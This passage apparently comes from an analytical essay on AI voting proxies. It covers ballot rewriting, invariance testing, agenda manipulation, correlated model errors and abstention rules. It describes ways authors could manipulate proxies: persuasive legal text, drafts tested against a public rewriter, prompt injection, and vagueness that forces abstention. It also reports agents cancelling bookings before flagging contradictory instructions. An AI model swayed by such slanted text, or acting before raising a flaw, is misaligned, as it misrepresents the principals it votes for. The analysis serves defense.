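| Opponents | Letting politicians run for office on taxpayers' money |

These descriptions mostly agree on what the law would change. They differ on which effect matters most, and the answer depends partly on values and partly on whether public funding would weaken big donors.

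A rewriter for a proxy can list a measure's provisions without picking a main point. Following the seven steps, it would write that state and local governments currently may not fund candidates' campaigns, except in certain cities and counties with their own charters. If the measure passed, any of these governments could choose to set up a funding programme. Candidates who took the money would have to show broad support and accept spending limits. The programmes could not use money set aside for schools, transport or public safety. The maximum fine for foreign contributions would triple. The state would spend a few hundred thousand dollars a year on advice, and any new programmes could cost much more.

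The proxy can then weigh these effects using what it knows about the principal. The same list works for a principal who cares most about taxes and for one who cares most about donors.

But the list never mentions big money, because weakening donors is something supporters hope for, not a rule in the measure. A principal who cares about donors would depend on the proxy to connect the measure to them. The rewriter could add one sentence on what supporters hope to achieve and one on what opponents fear, both labelled as claims.

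### Can any wording be neutral?

Critics can object that no wording is neutral, so a rewriter only replaces the author's slant with its own. The city table describes the charge as $5 a day. For someone who drives into the centre 230 days a year, that is $1,150 a year. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the charge sound much larger, and rereading the measure won't show which one to use.

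The objection is right about choices like this one, but some wordings are still more slanted than others. Telling Floridians they would get a $250,000 exemption a year before they would is worse than either way of stating the driving charge. A rule fixed in advance, such as always giving amounts in the units the measure uses, can settle some of the remaining choices.

Checking the rewrite against its source removes many false claims. In August 2026 an Arizona judge reviewed state legislators' official description of Proposition 212, which would tighten the state's school voucher rules. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Judge: Lawmakers wrote illegally misleading summary of vouchers initiative*, the legislators had written that the measure would let its organisers sue families who broke the new rules. The judge found no such power in the measure and ordered a rewrite, but rejected several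 other complaints about bias. In California, the Los Angeles Times reports, a judge tentatively found that the backers of Proposition 39 were misleading voters by claiming that requiring identification would make voting easier.

However, a source check doesn't show which of two accurate descriptions to use. A court upheld the "prohibits" wording for Proposition 39 as accurate, but that doesn't make the attorney general's earlier, milder description inaccurate.

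Asking both campaigns to approve the text would settle some of these choices. McEwen reports that the Scottish Government and both campaigns immediately accepted the new question on Scottish independence. But the question was still ambiguous about what independence would mean, so agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee that a text is clear.

Approval also depends on who takes part. Renwick and Hazell report in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* that UKIP, which wanted to leave the EU, lobbied against the yes-or-no question. Many members of the public sent the Commission similar comments, while the Labour Party made no official submission. Renwick and Hazell think the new question was fair to a voter in the polling station but may have helped the Leave campaign, because "Leave" is a better slogan than "Remain". Most local measures and DAO proposals have no organised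 campaigns, so there would often be nobody to ask for approval of the wording.

When there are no campaigns, two models can take their place. One writes the version supporters would prefer, the other writes the version opponents would prefer, and every line of both must pass the source check. The proxy then reads each version separately. If it gives an 81% chance of a yes on the supporters' version and 72% on the opponents' version, it votes yes either way. If it gives 56% and 43%, its vote depends on a choice of wording that no rule can settle, so it has good reason to abstain or ask the principal.

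This approach answers the objection better than the other two because nobody has to find the neutral wording. However, both versions may leave out the same thing, especially if one model writes both. Some disputes also have more than two sides. In Wales, Emyr Jones Parry, who had chaired an official inquiry into the Assembly's powers, thought the vote was mainly about how quickly the Assembly should gain powers. Cynog Dafis, a former politician, replied that this played down the UK Parliament's ability to refuse the Assembly's requests. A group campaigning for a no vote thought the question was which of the two bodies should make laws for Wales. The Electoral Commission concluded that no draft was likely to satisfy everyone. Two rewriters told only to favour yes or no could easily miss one of these views.

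## How a ballot's author can get around the defenses

A rewriter that works from a measure's legal text ignores the slogans around it, but an author can put persuasive wording in the legal text itself or use methods that don't need slanted wording. The evidence below comes from ordinary elections, company filings and other AI tasks, because nobody seems to have studied authors who write ballots to get around a voting proxy's defenses.

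### Persuasion inside the legal text

In 2018 Missouri voters approved a plan to have a nonpartisan state demographer draw state legislative districts. Two years later legislators asked them to undo it with Amendment 3, which abolished the demographer's role and gave the job to bipartisan commissions or judges. According to Vote Smart's *Missouri Redistricting Process and Criteria, Lobbying, and Campaign Finance Amendment*, the amendment also banned lobbyists' gifts to legislators, previously capped at $5, and cut the limit on donations to state senate candidates by $100.

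The legislators also wrote the official summary. According to KRCU (2020), it said the measure would ban all lobbyist gifts, reduce contribution limits and create "citizen-led independent bipartisan commissions". Eight citizens sued, and the Missouri Court of Appeals (2020) wrote a new summary. The court's version, which Ballotpedia (2020) quotes, says the measure would change a process voters approved in 2018. But it still lists the gift ban first, and the measure passed.

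The gift ban was part of the measure, so neither the court nor an AI rewriter could leave it out. A neutral rewrite can at least show how small the change is: "Now: lobbyists may give legislators gifts worth up to $5. If yes: no gifts." A proxy could still go wrong by counting two popular provisions against one unpopular one. To check for this, a tester can raise the current gift limit from $5 to $5,000 in a copy of the ballot. If the proxy's estimate hardly moves, the proxy is reacting to the topic of lobbying rather than to what the measure would change.

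Purpose clauses are harder to handle. A measure might begin, "The purpose of this act is to protect children from dangerous traffic." The sentence creates no duties, but a court might use it to interpret an unclear section, so deleting it could misstate the measure's legal effect. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall imagines a housing measure whose findings section contains phrases that its backers have tested on the major models. The rewriter's best option is to describe the clause without repeating it. For example, it could write, "Section 1 states a purpose. It creates no duties, but courts may use it to interpret sections 2 to 4." It can put the clause's original wording in a separate list of claims.

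Any persuasion that gets past the rewriter will usually push towards yes. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to look for passages in DAO proposals that suggest how to vote. When a model found a suggestion, it was to approve in at least 99.8% of cases. People rarely write proposals they oppose, so the slant that remains after rewriting won't cancel out across proposals.

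### Small real changes

An invariance test only requires a proxy to vote the same way on equivalent ballots. If an author lowers the city's driving charge from $5 to $4.95, the new measure has a different legal effect, so a proxy that rejected the $5 version may accept this one without failing the test. A proxy that stores its principal's vote for each canonical text will have no vote stored for the $4.95 version.

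A persistent author can try many slightly altered versions of a ballot. If each version independently has a 10% chance of passing because of noise or lucky wording, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Companies face a similar problem with shareholder proposals that return year after year. U.S. rules let a company leave out a proposal that is too similar to one that shareholders recently rejected by a wide margin. The SEC (2022) proposed to treat two proposals as the same only if they address the same subject and seek the same objective by the same means. A proponent could then escape the rule by changing any one of the three. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, objected that the SEC's changes would make the limits on proposals too easy to evade. But a broader definition would also block a revised proposal that fixed the fault shareholders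 had rejected it for.

A tester can avoid this dilemma because a test doesn't have to classify two ballots as the same or different. It can use inequalities instead. If the principal's only objection to the charge is its cost, then

P(yes | $6) ≤ P(yes | $5) ≤ P(yes | $4.95)

and a five-cent cut should barely change the estimate. If the estimate jumps from 35% to 60%, something other than the price is probably responsible.

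Some small edits have large effects. For example, changing "must" to "may" in the section on bus spending would remove the guarantee that the money goes to buses. So when a proxy changes its vote on a revised measure, it should name the altered rule that explains the change. The tester can then alter only that rule and see whether the vote still changes.

### What happens if the measure fails

A voter chooses between a proposal and whatever follows its rejection, and the ballot's author can sometimes set both. Suppose the principal thinks the town library should get $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will accept any budget that is closer to $10 million than the fallback is.

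| Library's budget if the measure fails | Budgets she would accept |
|---|---|
| $8 million | Between $8 million and $12 million |
| $4 million | Between $4 million and $16 million |
| Nothing | Between nothing and $20 million |

An author who wants $15 million for the library can get the voter's vote by setting the fallback below $5 million. Neither defense prevents this. The canonical form states both budgets correctly, and changing the fallback changes the ballot's legal effect, so an invariance test doesn't require the proxy's vote to stay the same.

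The rewriter can still say whether the fallback is a rule or a threat. "If no, the library will close" might mean that the law provides no other money, or only that the council says it won't propose another budget. If it is a threat, the principal may do better to vote no and wait. Suppose her ideal budget is $10 million, and that after a no vote the council would propose that amount with probability *q* and otherwise let the library close. Accepting $15 million leaves her $5 million from her ideal. Rejecting it leaves her $10(1 − *q*) million away on average, which is less than $5 million if *q* is above 1/2. The proxy therefore has to forecast what the council would do after a no vote.

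A standing rule about what happens after a rejection would be more reliable than a forecast. If rejection always kept last year's budget in place, the ballot's author could no longer choose what the proposal is compared with.

### Drafting against a known test

People change their writing when they know machines will read it. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in company reports. Quartz's *a 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* reports that companies then used those words significantly less, with the steepest declines for "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late". Cao's *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* links the fall in negative language to the growth of machine readership. The effect was stronger in companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside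 finance.

Advisers now tell companies to consider AI readers when preparing for shareholder votes. Much of the advice is harmless. Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* recommends consistent terms and plain explanations, and Labrador's *Making Board Disclosures AI Legible* recommends putting figures in searchable text as well as graphics. Both would help a proxy read accurately. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts that rival campaigns will go further and argue over which data sources and weightings investors' AI systems should use.

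If a canonicalizer is public, an author can test drafts on it before filing one, so a low average error rate gives little protection. If the canonicalizer misstates 2% of drafts in the author's favour, an author who tries 200 independent drafts has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one such draft.

One response is to keep secret the model that turns people's opinions into bullet points, as Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. But their experiments used the public model GPT-4.1 Nano as a stand-in, so their results don't show how much secrecy would help. They also warn that some manipulation could survive the structured format whichever model does the rewriting.

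Keeping the rewriter secret has serious drawbacks. Outsiders can't test whether it describes tax cuts more favorably than tax rises. Honest authors can't check that it represents their measure accurately, while an author with an inside contact has an advantage over everyone else. Companies already worry about something similar. EIN Presswire's *A Proxy Odyssey* points out that widely available reports from proxy advisers help companies anticipate investors' concerns, and that they would lose this help if investors used private AI systems instead.

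The organisation can keep most of its test open to scrutiny by drawing the variants at random. It publishes its rules and a large pool of possible changes to a ballot, but draws from the pool only after the author has filed the final text. If the test always used the same ten changes, the author could look for a slanted phrase that passed all ten. Ten random changes have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of exposing a phrase that makes a proxy flip its vote on 20% of the pool. The organisers can base the draw on public lottery numbers so that they can't choose convenient variants either.

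If part of the system must stay secret until the vote, the organisers can publish a cryptographic hash of it beforehand and the part itself afterwards, so anyone can check that nobody changed it in between.

Using several rewriters helps less than one might expect because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

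But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that sent every disagreement to a person would have missed an error on at most 1.6% of questions. That person would have had many questions to check. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of questions, so the models must have disagreed on at least 7.9%, and with 15 models the true share is probably far higher. Using two or three rewriters and sending their disagreements to a human checker would be more practical than taking a majority vote of a large panel.

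### Ambiguous ballots and forced abstention

If proxies abstain when they fail an invariance test, an author can gain by making opponents' proxies fail. Suppose a city measure reads, "The city shall build flats on the Mill Street car park while keeping appropriate parking." Of 1,000 principals, 450 want the flats however much parking remains, and 350 oppose them in any case. The other 200 would accept the flats if every parking space stayed, but would vote no on this text because it doesn't promise that.

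A tester now produces two variants, one that keeps "all existing parking" and one that keeps "some parking". The 200 proxies vote yes on one and no on the other, so they fail the test and abstain.

| | Yes | No | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals vote for themselves | 450 | 550 | 0 | Fails |
| Proxies that fail the test abstain | 450 | 350 | 200 | Passes |

The vagueness might also lead some supporters' proxies to abstain. If 10% of them did, the measure would get 405 votes. It would still pass, because it would need only more than about 26% of the opponents' proxies to abstain, and 36% do in this example.

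The effect depends on the voting rule. If a measure needed the support of more than half of all 1,000 principals, an abstention would count the same as a no, and the author would gain nothing from it. A few abstentions can matter a great deal where voting power is concentrated. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in Compound and Uniswap, two financial services that run on Ethereum. The analysis found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes.

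In company votes, a shareholder who stays silent may let someone else decide how her shares are voted. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), a proposed rule, would more often let companies that hold a shareholder's proxy vote her shares at their own discretion on proposals left out of the company's materials. Shareholders could opt out, and an AI proxy might have to do so on its principal's behalf to keep her shares from counting for either side.

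The best reply to the car park ballot is to fix the test. Neither variant is equivalent to the original, because each settles a question the original leaves open. The proxy should instead predict how the city would interpret "appropriate". Suppose one of the 200 principals values the project at 1 if every space stays and at −3 if some are removed, and the proxy estimates a 40% chance that some will be removed. The expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the proxy should vote no. It has reason to abstain only if it can't make a reasonable forecast.

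An organisation could also discourage vague wording by running the proxies before the vote and returning the ballot for redrafting if, say, more than a tenth of them can't reach an answer. The Mill Street measure's author would then have to say how many parking spaces would remain.

### Errors that many proxies share

Independent errors partly cancel out in a large vote, but shared errors don't. Suppose 4,800 of 10,000 principals would vote yes and 5,200 would vote no. If each proxy has a 10% chance of getting its principal's vote wrong, independently of the others, the expected number of yes votes is 4,320 + 520 = 4,840. The actual number will rarely be more than 60 votes away from that, so the measure fails.

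Now suppose the only errors come from one phrase, which makes a tenth of the opponents' proxies vote yes. The measure gets 4,800 + 520 = 5,320 votes and passes. The proxies make about half as many errors as before, but all of them help the author.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far copies of one model err together. Ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions that play on common misconceptions. The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, averaged 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The number of independent forecasters to which *N* such agents are equivalent is

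*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten agents this gives about 1.4, and even 1,000 agents would give no more. In the experiment, markets with 40 agents were no more accurate than a single agent.

Preference optimization was part of the cause. This stage of training teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer, and in one 8-billion-parameter model it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Most assistants that a developer might use for a proxy have had this kind of training.

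Voting proxies should have less correlated errors than these agents, because each proxy has different evidence about a different person. The agents were also small models answering questions chosen to mislead. But even a weak correlation matters in a large electorate. Under the formula, 10,000 proxies with ρ = 0.05 are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

Using different models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even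 when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily reduce this problem.

It is unclear how concentrated the market for proxies will be. Hall imagines three systems casting 80% of proxy votes, so a campaign would only need to study three models. According to the article on Mondaq, votes will instead become less uniform as investors bring decisions in-house. Both could be partly right, since investors might write very different voting policies and still use the same few models to read the ballots.

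Canonicalization can make shared errors worse, because one mistaken line in a shared rewrite reaches every proxy. Assigning principals at random to three rewriters would usually limit a mistake to about a third of the principals, but proxies for two people with identical views might then vote differently by chance. For a major public ballot, a single text that many people have checked seems better. A small DAO with nobody to check its texts has more reason to use several rewriters.

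An audit after the vote can reveal shared errors. In the slanted-phrase example, if the organisation asked a random sample of 400 principals how they would have voted, it would find about 21 whose proxies had wrongly voted yes and none whose proxies had wrongly voted no. Unrelated errors would rarely all favour the same side.

### Which questions reach the ballot

An author can also get a different result by asking different questions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose board decides by majority whether prices will rise. The chair wants the board to say yes but knows that most members would vote no, so the chair replaces that question with two others.

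| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? (added) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board accepts both new statements, which together imply that prices will rise. The same method works on a city ballot. Most residents might reject a driving charge, but one majority could vote to cut traffic by a fifth and a different majority could agree that any such cut should come from a charge.

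Every member of the board is consistent, so they would all pass an invariance test. Dietrich assumes that people's judgments don't depend on which questions are on the agenda, and adds that dropping this assumption would open further ways to manipulate the result. Perfect invariance testing and canonicalization would make the assumption true of proxies, but the ballot's author could still manipulate the result by choosing the questions.

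Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem either. Dietrich considers rules that always produce complete and consistent group answers. If changing the agenda must never reverse an answer, even one only implied by other answers, then for any agenda with more than one issue, the rule must either copy one person's judgments or give the same result whatever people think.

Majority voting gives a weaker guarantee when the questions form a scale, such as whether the driving charge should be at least $3, at least $5 or at least $8. The guarantee covers only answers that the group gives explicitly. With an odd number of voters, the majority's answers are always consistent, and the answer about $5 doesn't depend on which other amounts are on the ballot. A city could therefore ask about a range of amounts instead of letting the author pick one.

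When options don't form a scale, it helps to separate control over the order of votes from control over which options are on the agenda. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) explains that the order hardly matters when the voting rule combines people's rankings into a single consistent ranking. An organisation whose proxies submit full rankings could use such a rule to stop the chair from exploiting a majority cycle, but the chair could still leave an option off the list.

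Sometimes a question never reaches the ballot. The Microsoft and Disney proposals in Hall's experiments were shareholder proposals, and a federal rule determines when companies must include these in their voting materials. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind that rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' governing documents. If a company then stopped accepting proposals on human rights, even a perfect proxy could not express its principal's view by voting on one.

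Proxies could help here by suggesting questions as well as answering them. If the proxies of 5% of members predicted that those members would want a vote on a subject, the organisation could ask them directly and put the question on the ballot if enough agreed. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold and word the question. Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that the designers of a system for combining people's values can't use the combined values to choose its basic rules, because those rules determine the combined values. Letting members vote on who may set the agenda raises the same problem, since somebody has to write that ballot too.

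## Testing and rewriting compared with abstaining and asking

Even if a ballot's author can't get around a defense, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. A proxy that is unsure of its principal's view can also ask her or abstain, so testing and rewriting are worthwhile only if they do better than these two rules.

### When to infer, ask or abstain

Let *p* be the chance that the inferred vote is right and *L* the loss from a wrong vote, with a right vote counting as no loss. The proxy should infer if

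(1 − *p*)*L* < the cost of asking, and (1 − *p*)*L* < the cost of abstaining

and otherwise choose the cheaper of asking and abstaining. Suppose a wrong vote costs 10, a question costs the principal 2 in time and attention, and an abstention costs 3. The proxy should then infer when *p* is above 0.8 and ask when it is below. If it can't reach the principal, it should infer when *p* is above 0.7 and abstain when it is below.

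A vote for the right side adds one to that side's lead, a vote for the wrong side takes one away, and an abstention leaves the lead as it was. If only the result mattered, abstaining would do half as much harm as voting wrongly, or 5 if a wrong vote counts as 10. The proxy would then never have a reason to abstain, because its best guess on a yes-or-no question should be right at least half the time. An abstain rule makes sense only if a wrong vote does some further harm, perhaps because the principal minds a vote against her wishes more than a missed one. If a wrong vote counts as 10 and an abstention as 3, the effect on the result accounts for 6 of the 10, and this further harm for the other 4.

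A 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer in recognition systems. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that an AI agent should ask a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden on the user. In one of the paper's four tasks, the agent saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds of flight selection and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer, much as a proxy predicts a vote from earlier votes. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

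One alternative was to ask the voter whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, but this ignores the stakes. If a wrong vote on the colour of the park benches and a question to the voter each count as a loss of 2, inferring the vote has an expected loss of at most 1, so the proxy should never ask about the benches.

### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of ballots are wording-sensitive and the rest are stable. The proxy votes correctly on 60% of the sensitive ballots and 90% of the stable ones. The costs are the same as before. A test catches 75% of the sensitive ballots and wrongly flags 20% of the stable ones.

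| Rule | Loss per sensitive ballot | Loss per stable ballot | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always infer | 4 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Always ask | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Always abstain | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Perfect test, ask if flagged | 2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Imperfect test, ask if flagged | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| Imperfect test, abstain if flagged | 3.25 | 1.4 | 1.77 |

If the proxy runs the imperfect test and asks the voter about flagged ballots, the loss is 0.14 per ballot lower than if it always infers. The test is therefore worth running only if doing so adds less than 0.14 per ballot to the loss. If the proxy abstains on flagged ballots instead, the loss is higher than with no test.

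The test flags 31% of all ballots, and about half of those are stable, so the proxy's guess on a flagged ballot is still right about 75% of the time. The expected loss from guessing is 2.45, which is more than the loss from asking but less than the loss from abstaining. For abstaining to be better than guessing, a test that catches 75% of sensitive ballots would have to flag fewer than about 9% of stable ones, and false alarms from faulty variants could easily push the rate above that.

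The example assumes that there are only two kinds of ballot, that every wrong vote causes the same loss, and that the principal always replies correctly and in time. It also assumes that each question causes her a loss of 2, however many she has already answered. The next table varies this loss and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost of asking | Always infer | Always ask | Imperfect test, ask if flagged |
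|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| 2.5 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 1.62 |

The test is the best choice only when a question costs between about 1.2 and 2.45. The proxy should ask about every ballot if questions cost less than that, and never ask if they cost more.

### Rewriting in the same model

A test sorts ballots, whereas rewriting is meant to raise *p*, though it won't always do so. If a ballot is sensitive because the proxy knows too little about its principal, a neutral text will make the vote consistent but no more likely to be right.

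Suppose rewriting raises *p* to 0.9 on half of the sensitive ballots and leaves it at 0.6 on the other half. The average loss falls from 1.60 to 1.30, which is lower than the loss with the imperfect test. But rewriting can introduce mistakes. If a serious mistake makes the vote no better than a coin toss, the gain disappears once about 8% of rewrites contain one. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile here only if the rewrites are checked, since about 22% of the unchecked 12-line rewrites in the earlier example contained a serious mistake, compared with about 2% after a check.

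Rewriting also makes testing less valuable. Only 10% of ballots would still be sensitive, so the test would find fewer real problems while raising slightly more false alarms. Testing and then asking would now increase the loss from 1.30 to 1.33. The test would be worth adding only if it flagged fewer than about 17% of stable ballots.

### Running costs

Rewriting a ballot takes far fewer model calls than testing it, because all principals can share one rewrite. An organisation with 10,000 principals would need little more than the 10,000 calls it would make anyway. Testers can share the variants too, but they have to run them separately for each principal, because the same phrase may change one proxy's vote and not another's. Running each of 11 versions twice per principal would take 220,000 calls for a single ballot. Reliably detecting a moderate effect would take 1,694 runs for each principal,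 or about 17 million calls in total.

Testing a random sample of principals takes much less work than testing all of them. If none of 200 randomly chosen proxies changes its vote, then probably fewer than 1.5% of proxies in the whole organisation would. The sample can show that a ballot is safe for most people, but it can't identify the few principals whose proxies would still change their votes.

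Model calls can run in parallel, so people cause most of the delay. Someone has to check the variants or the rewrite against the original measure, which may take days if the measure is long. A proxy that asks its principal also has to wait for a reply, so asking suits a referendum announced months ahead better than a DAO vote that closes tomorrow.

The demand on the principal's attention is the hardest drawback of asking to measure. With 100 ballots a year, a proxy using the imperfect test in the example would ask her 31 questions, 16 of them about stable ballots. The 31st question may well annoy her more than the first. Timing also matters, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption. If deadlines allow, a proxy could save its questions for one sitting a month. The answers may also help with later ballots,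 which the simple model doesn't account for.

### Do models know when to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that the models should have declined to answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Models struggled with questions that lacked necessary details and with questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint. A proxy can face both kinds of question when it votes on something its principal has never discussed. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average.

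Those models are now old, but newer ones had similar trouble. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as changing a travel booking. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting instructions, that should have made the model refuse or ask. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both tasks right most often, in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%, and was the only model that did better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones.

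Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A proxy would make the same mistake if it cast a vote and only then asked about it, and many voting systems would not let it take the vote back.

When the flaw came to light partway through a task, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had received the evidence. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. A developer therefore shouldn't let the model decide whether to vote. The model can output a probability, and ordinary software can use it to compare the downsides of each option and block the vote until that comparison is done.

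The reported probability may be wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined predictions about individuals across 31 datasets. The models' probabilities were often consistently too high or too low, but predictions closer to 0 or 1 still tended to be more accurate. A proxy's estimates could therefore be useful for ranking ballots by doubtfulness even if they are too inaccurate for calculating a loss. If a proxy reports 90% on a group of ballots but is right on 75% of them, the rule should use 0.75. This raises the expected loss from 1 to 2.5 and makes asking the better choice.

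Accuracy also varies between people. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether smartphone apps should get access to data such as a user's location or contacts. The models matched the majority's decision on up to 86% of tasks, but agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. Giving the model a user's stated preferences raised agreement to as much as 100% for some people and lowered it for others. A proxy therefore needs an estimate of *p* for each principal, since an average could be badly wrong for many of them.

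### Disagreement and stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is would take much less computation than comparing its answers across paraphrases. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang and Chen, 2024) found that agreement across rephrased questions gave better-calibrated estimates of uncertainty than its baseline. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared several signals across 16 models. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

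| Type of task | Stated confidence | Agreement across paraphrases | Agreement across repeats of the same text | Stability after adding a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Statistics | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Long factual answers | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
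| Short factual answers | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Paraphrasing the question predicted errors better than stated confidence did on all six benchmarks, but slightly worse than repeating the original question. The best signal came from putting an irrelevant sentence on the same broad topic before the question and checking whether the answers shifted. A tester could easily do this with a ballot, and it avoids the risk that a paraphrase changes the question.

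Stated confidence did better in other studies. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) found that it beat agreement between repeated answers on average in three reasoning models, and that combining the two signals worked better still. With two runs, the combination scored 0.75 on humanities subjects, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.63 for agreement. But in law, probably the closest of the paper's 17 tasks to reading ballots, agreement scored slightly higher than stated confidence (0.61 compared with 0.59), and the combination reached only 0.65.

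In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence scored 0.94 and 0.96, while agreement with three further answers scored 0.79 and 0.77. Agreement did worse partly because a model can repeat a misconception every time. For 6 of the models' 17 wrong answers, all three further answers agreed with the original. With so few errors, the exact scores are uncertain.

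Stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that it exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points in five models. Stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence score but kept the answer fixed, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed 0.8, which is also the value of *p* at which the proxy in the worked example switches from asking to inferring.

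Paraphrasing is not generally better than other signals at predicting errors, so a developer should probably combine two or three signals that take little compute. But only paraphrasing can show that a slanted phrase decided the proxy's vote, because that requires testing a version without the phrase.

All these experiments used tasks whose answers researchers could check. Predicting a particular person's vote may be different, so the developer should compare the signals on votes the principal has cast but the proxy hasn't seen.

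### AI votes for people who would abstain

When a proxy abstains, other voters decide the result. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studies the effects of AI voting for people who would otherwise abstain. The researchers gave six language models profiles of real voters in three U.S. national elections and in a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose which local projects to fund. The models' choices matched the voters' own 84.5% of the time in the two-way U.S. contests. On Aarau's long list of projects, average agreement was 28% in a survey before the vote and under 6% in the vote itself.

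With the losses assumed in the worked example, 84.5% accuracy would justify inferring the vote, since the expected loss is 1.55, but the Aarau results would not. All the models are old, but choosing from a long list of projects is harder for any proxy than voting yes or no. The models' choices also depended more on the ballot format than people's did. People's choices were 97% consistent between formats such as approving projects and giving them points, compared with 71% to 76% for four of the models.

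Majumdar and colleagues then used survey answers to identify the Aarau voters most likely to abstain, removed their votes and had AI vote in their place. They counted votes with the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. Replacing 94 of 126 voters with low political engagement recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than replacing randomly chosen voters.

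This is much better than the poor match with individual votes would suggest. Some of the errors presumably cancelled out, and equal shares is fairly insensitive to who votes. Even without AI, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same when 80% of voters were missing. A good collective result is therefore weak evidence that a proxy votes correctly for any particular principal. The people treated as abstainers had also all voted, so real abstainers could be harder to predict.

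The study suggests a drawback of abstention that the worked example leaves out. A proxy will usually know least about people who rarely vote or express opinions, so if it abstains whenever it is unsure, it will fail to represent many of the people who most needed a proxy. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish them from people who abstain deliberately, who might not want AI representation. Principals should therefore be able to tell a proxy not to vote on a subject.

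### The case for asking

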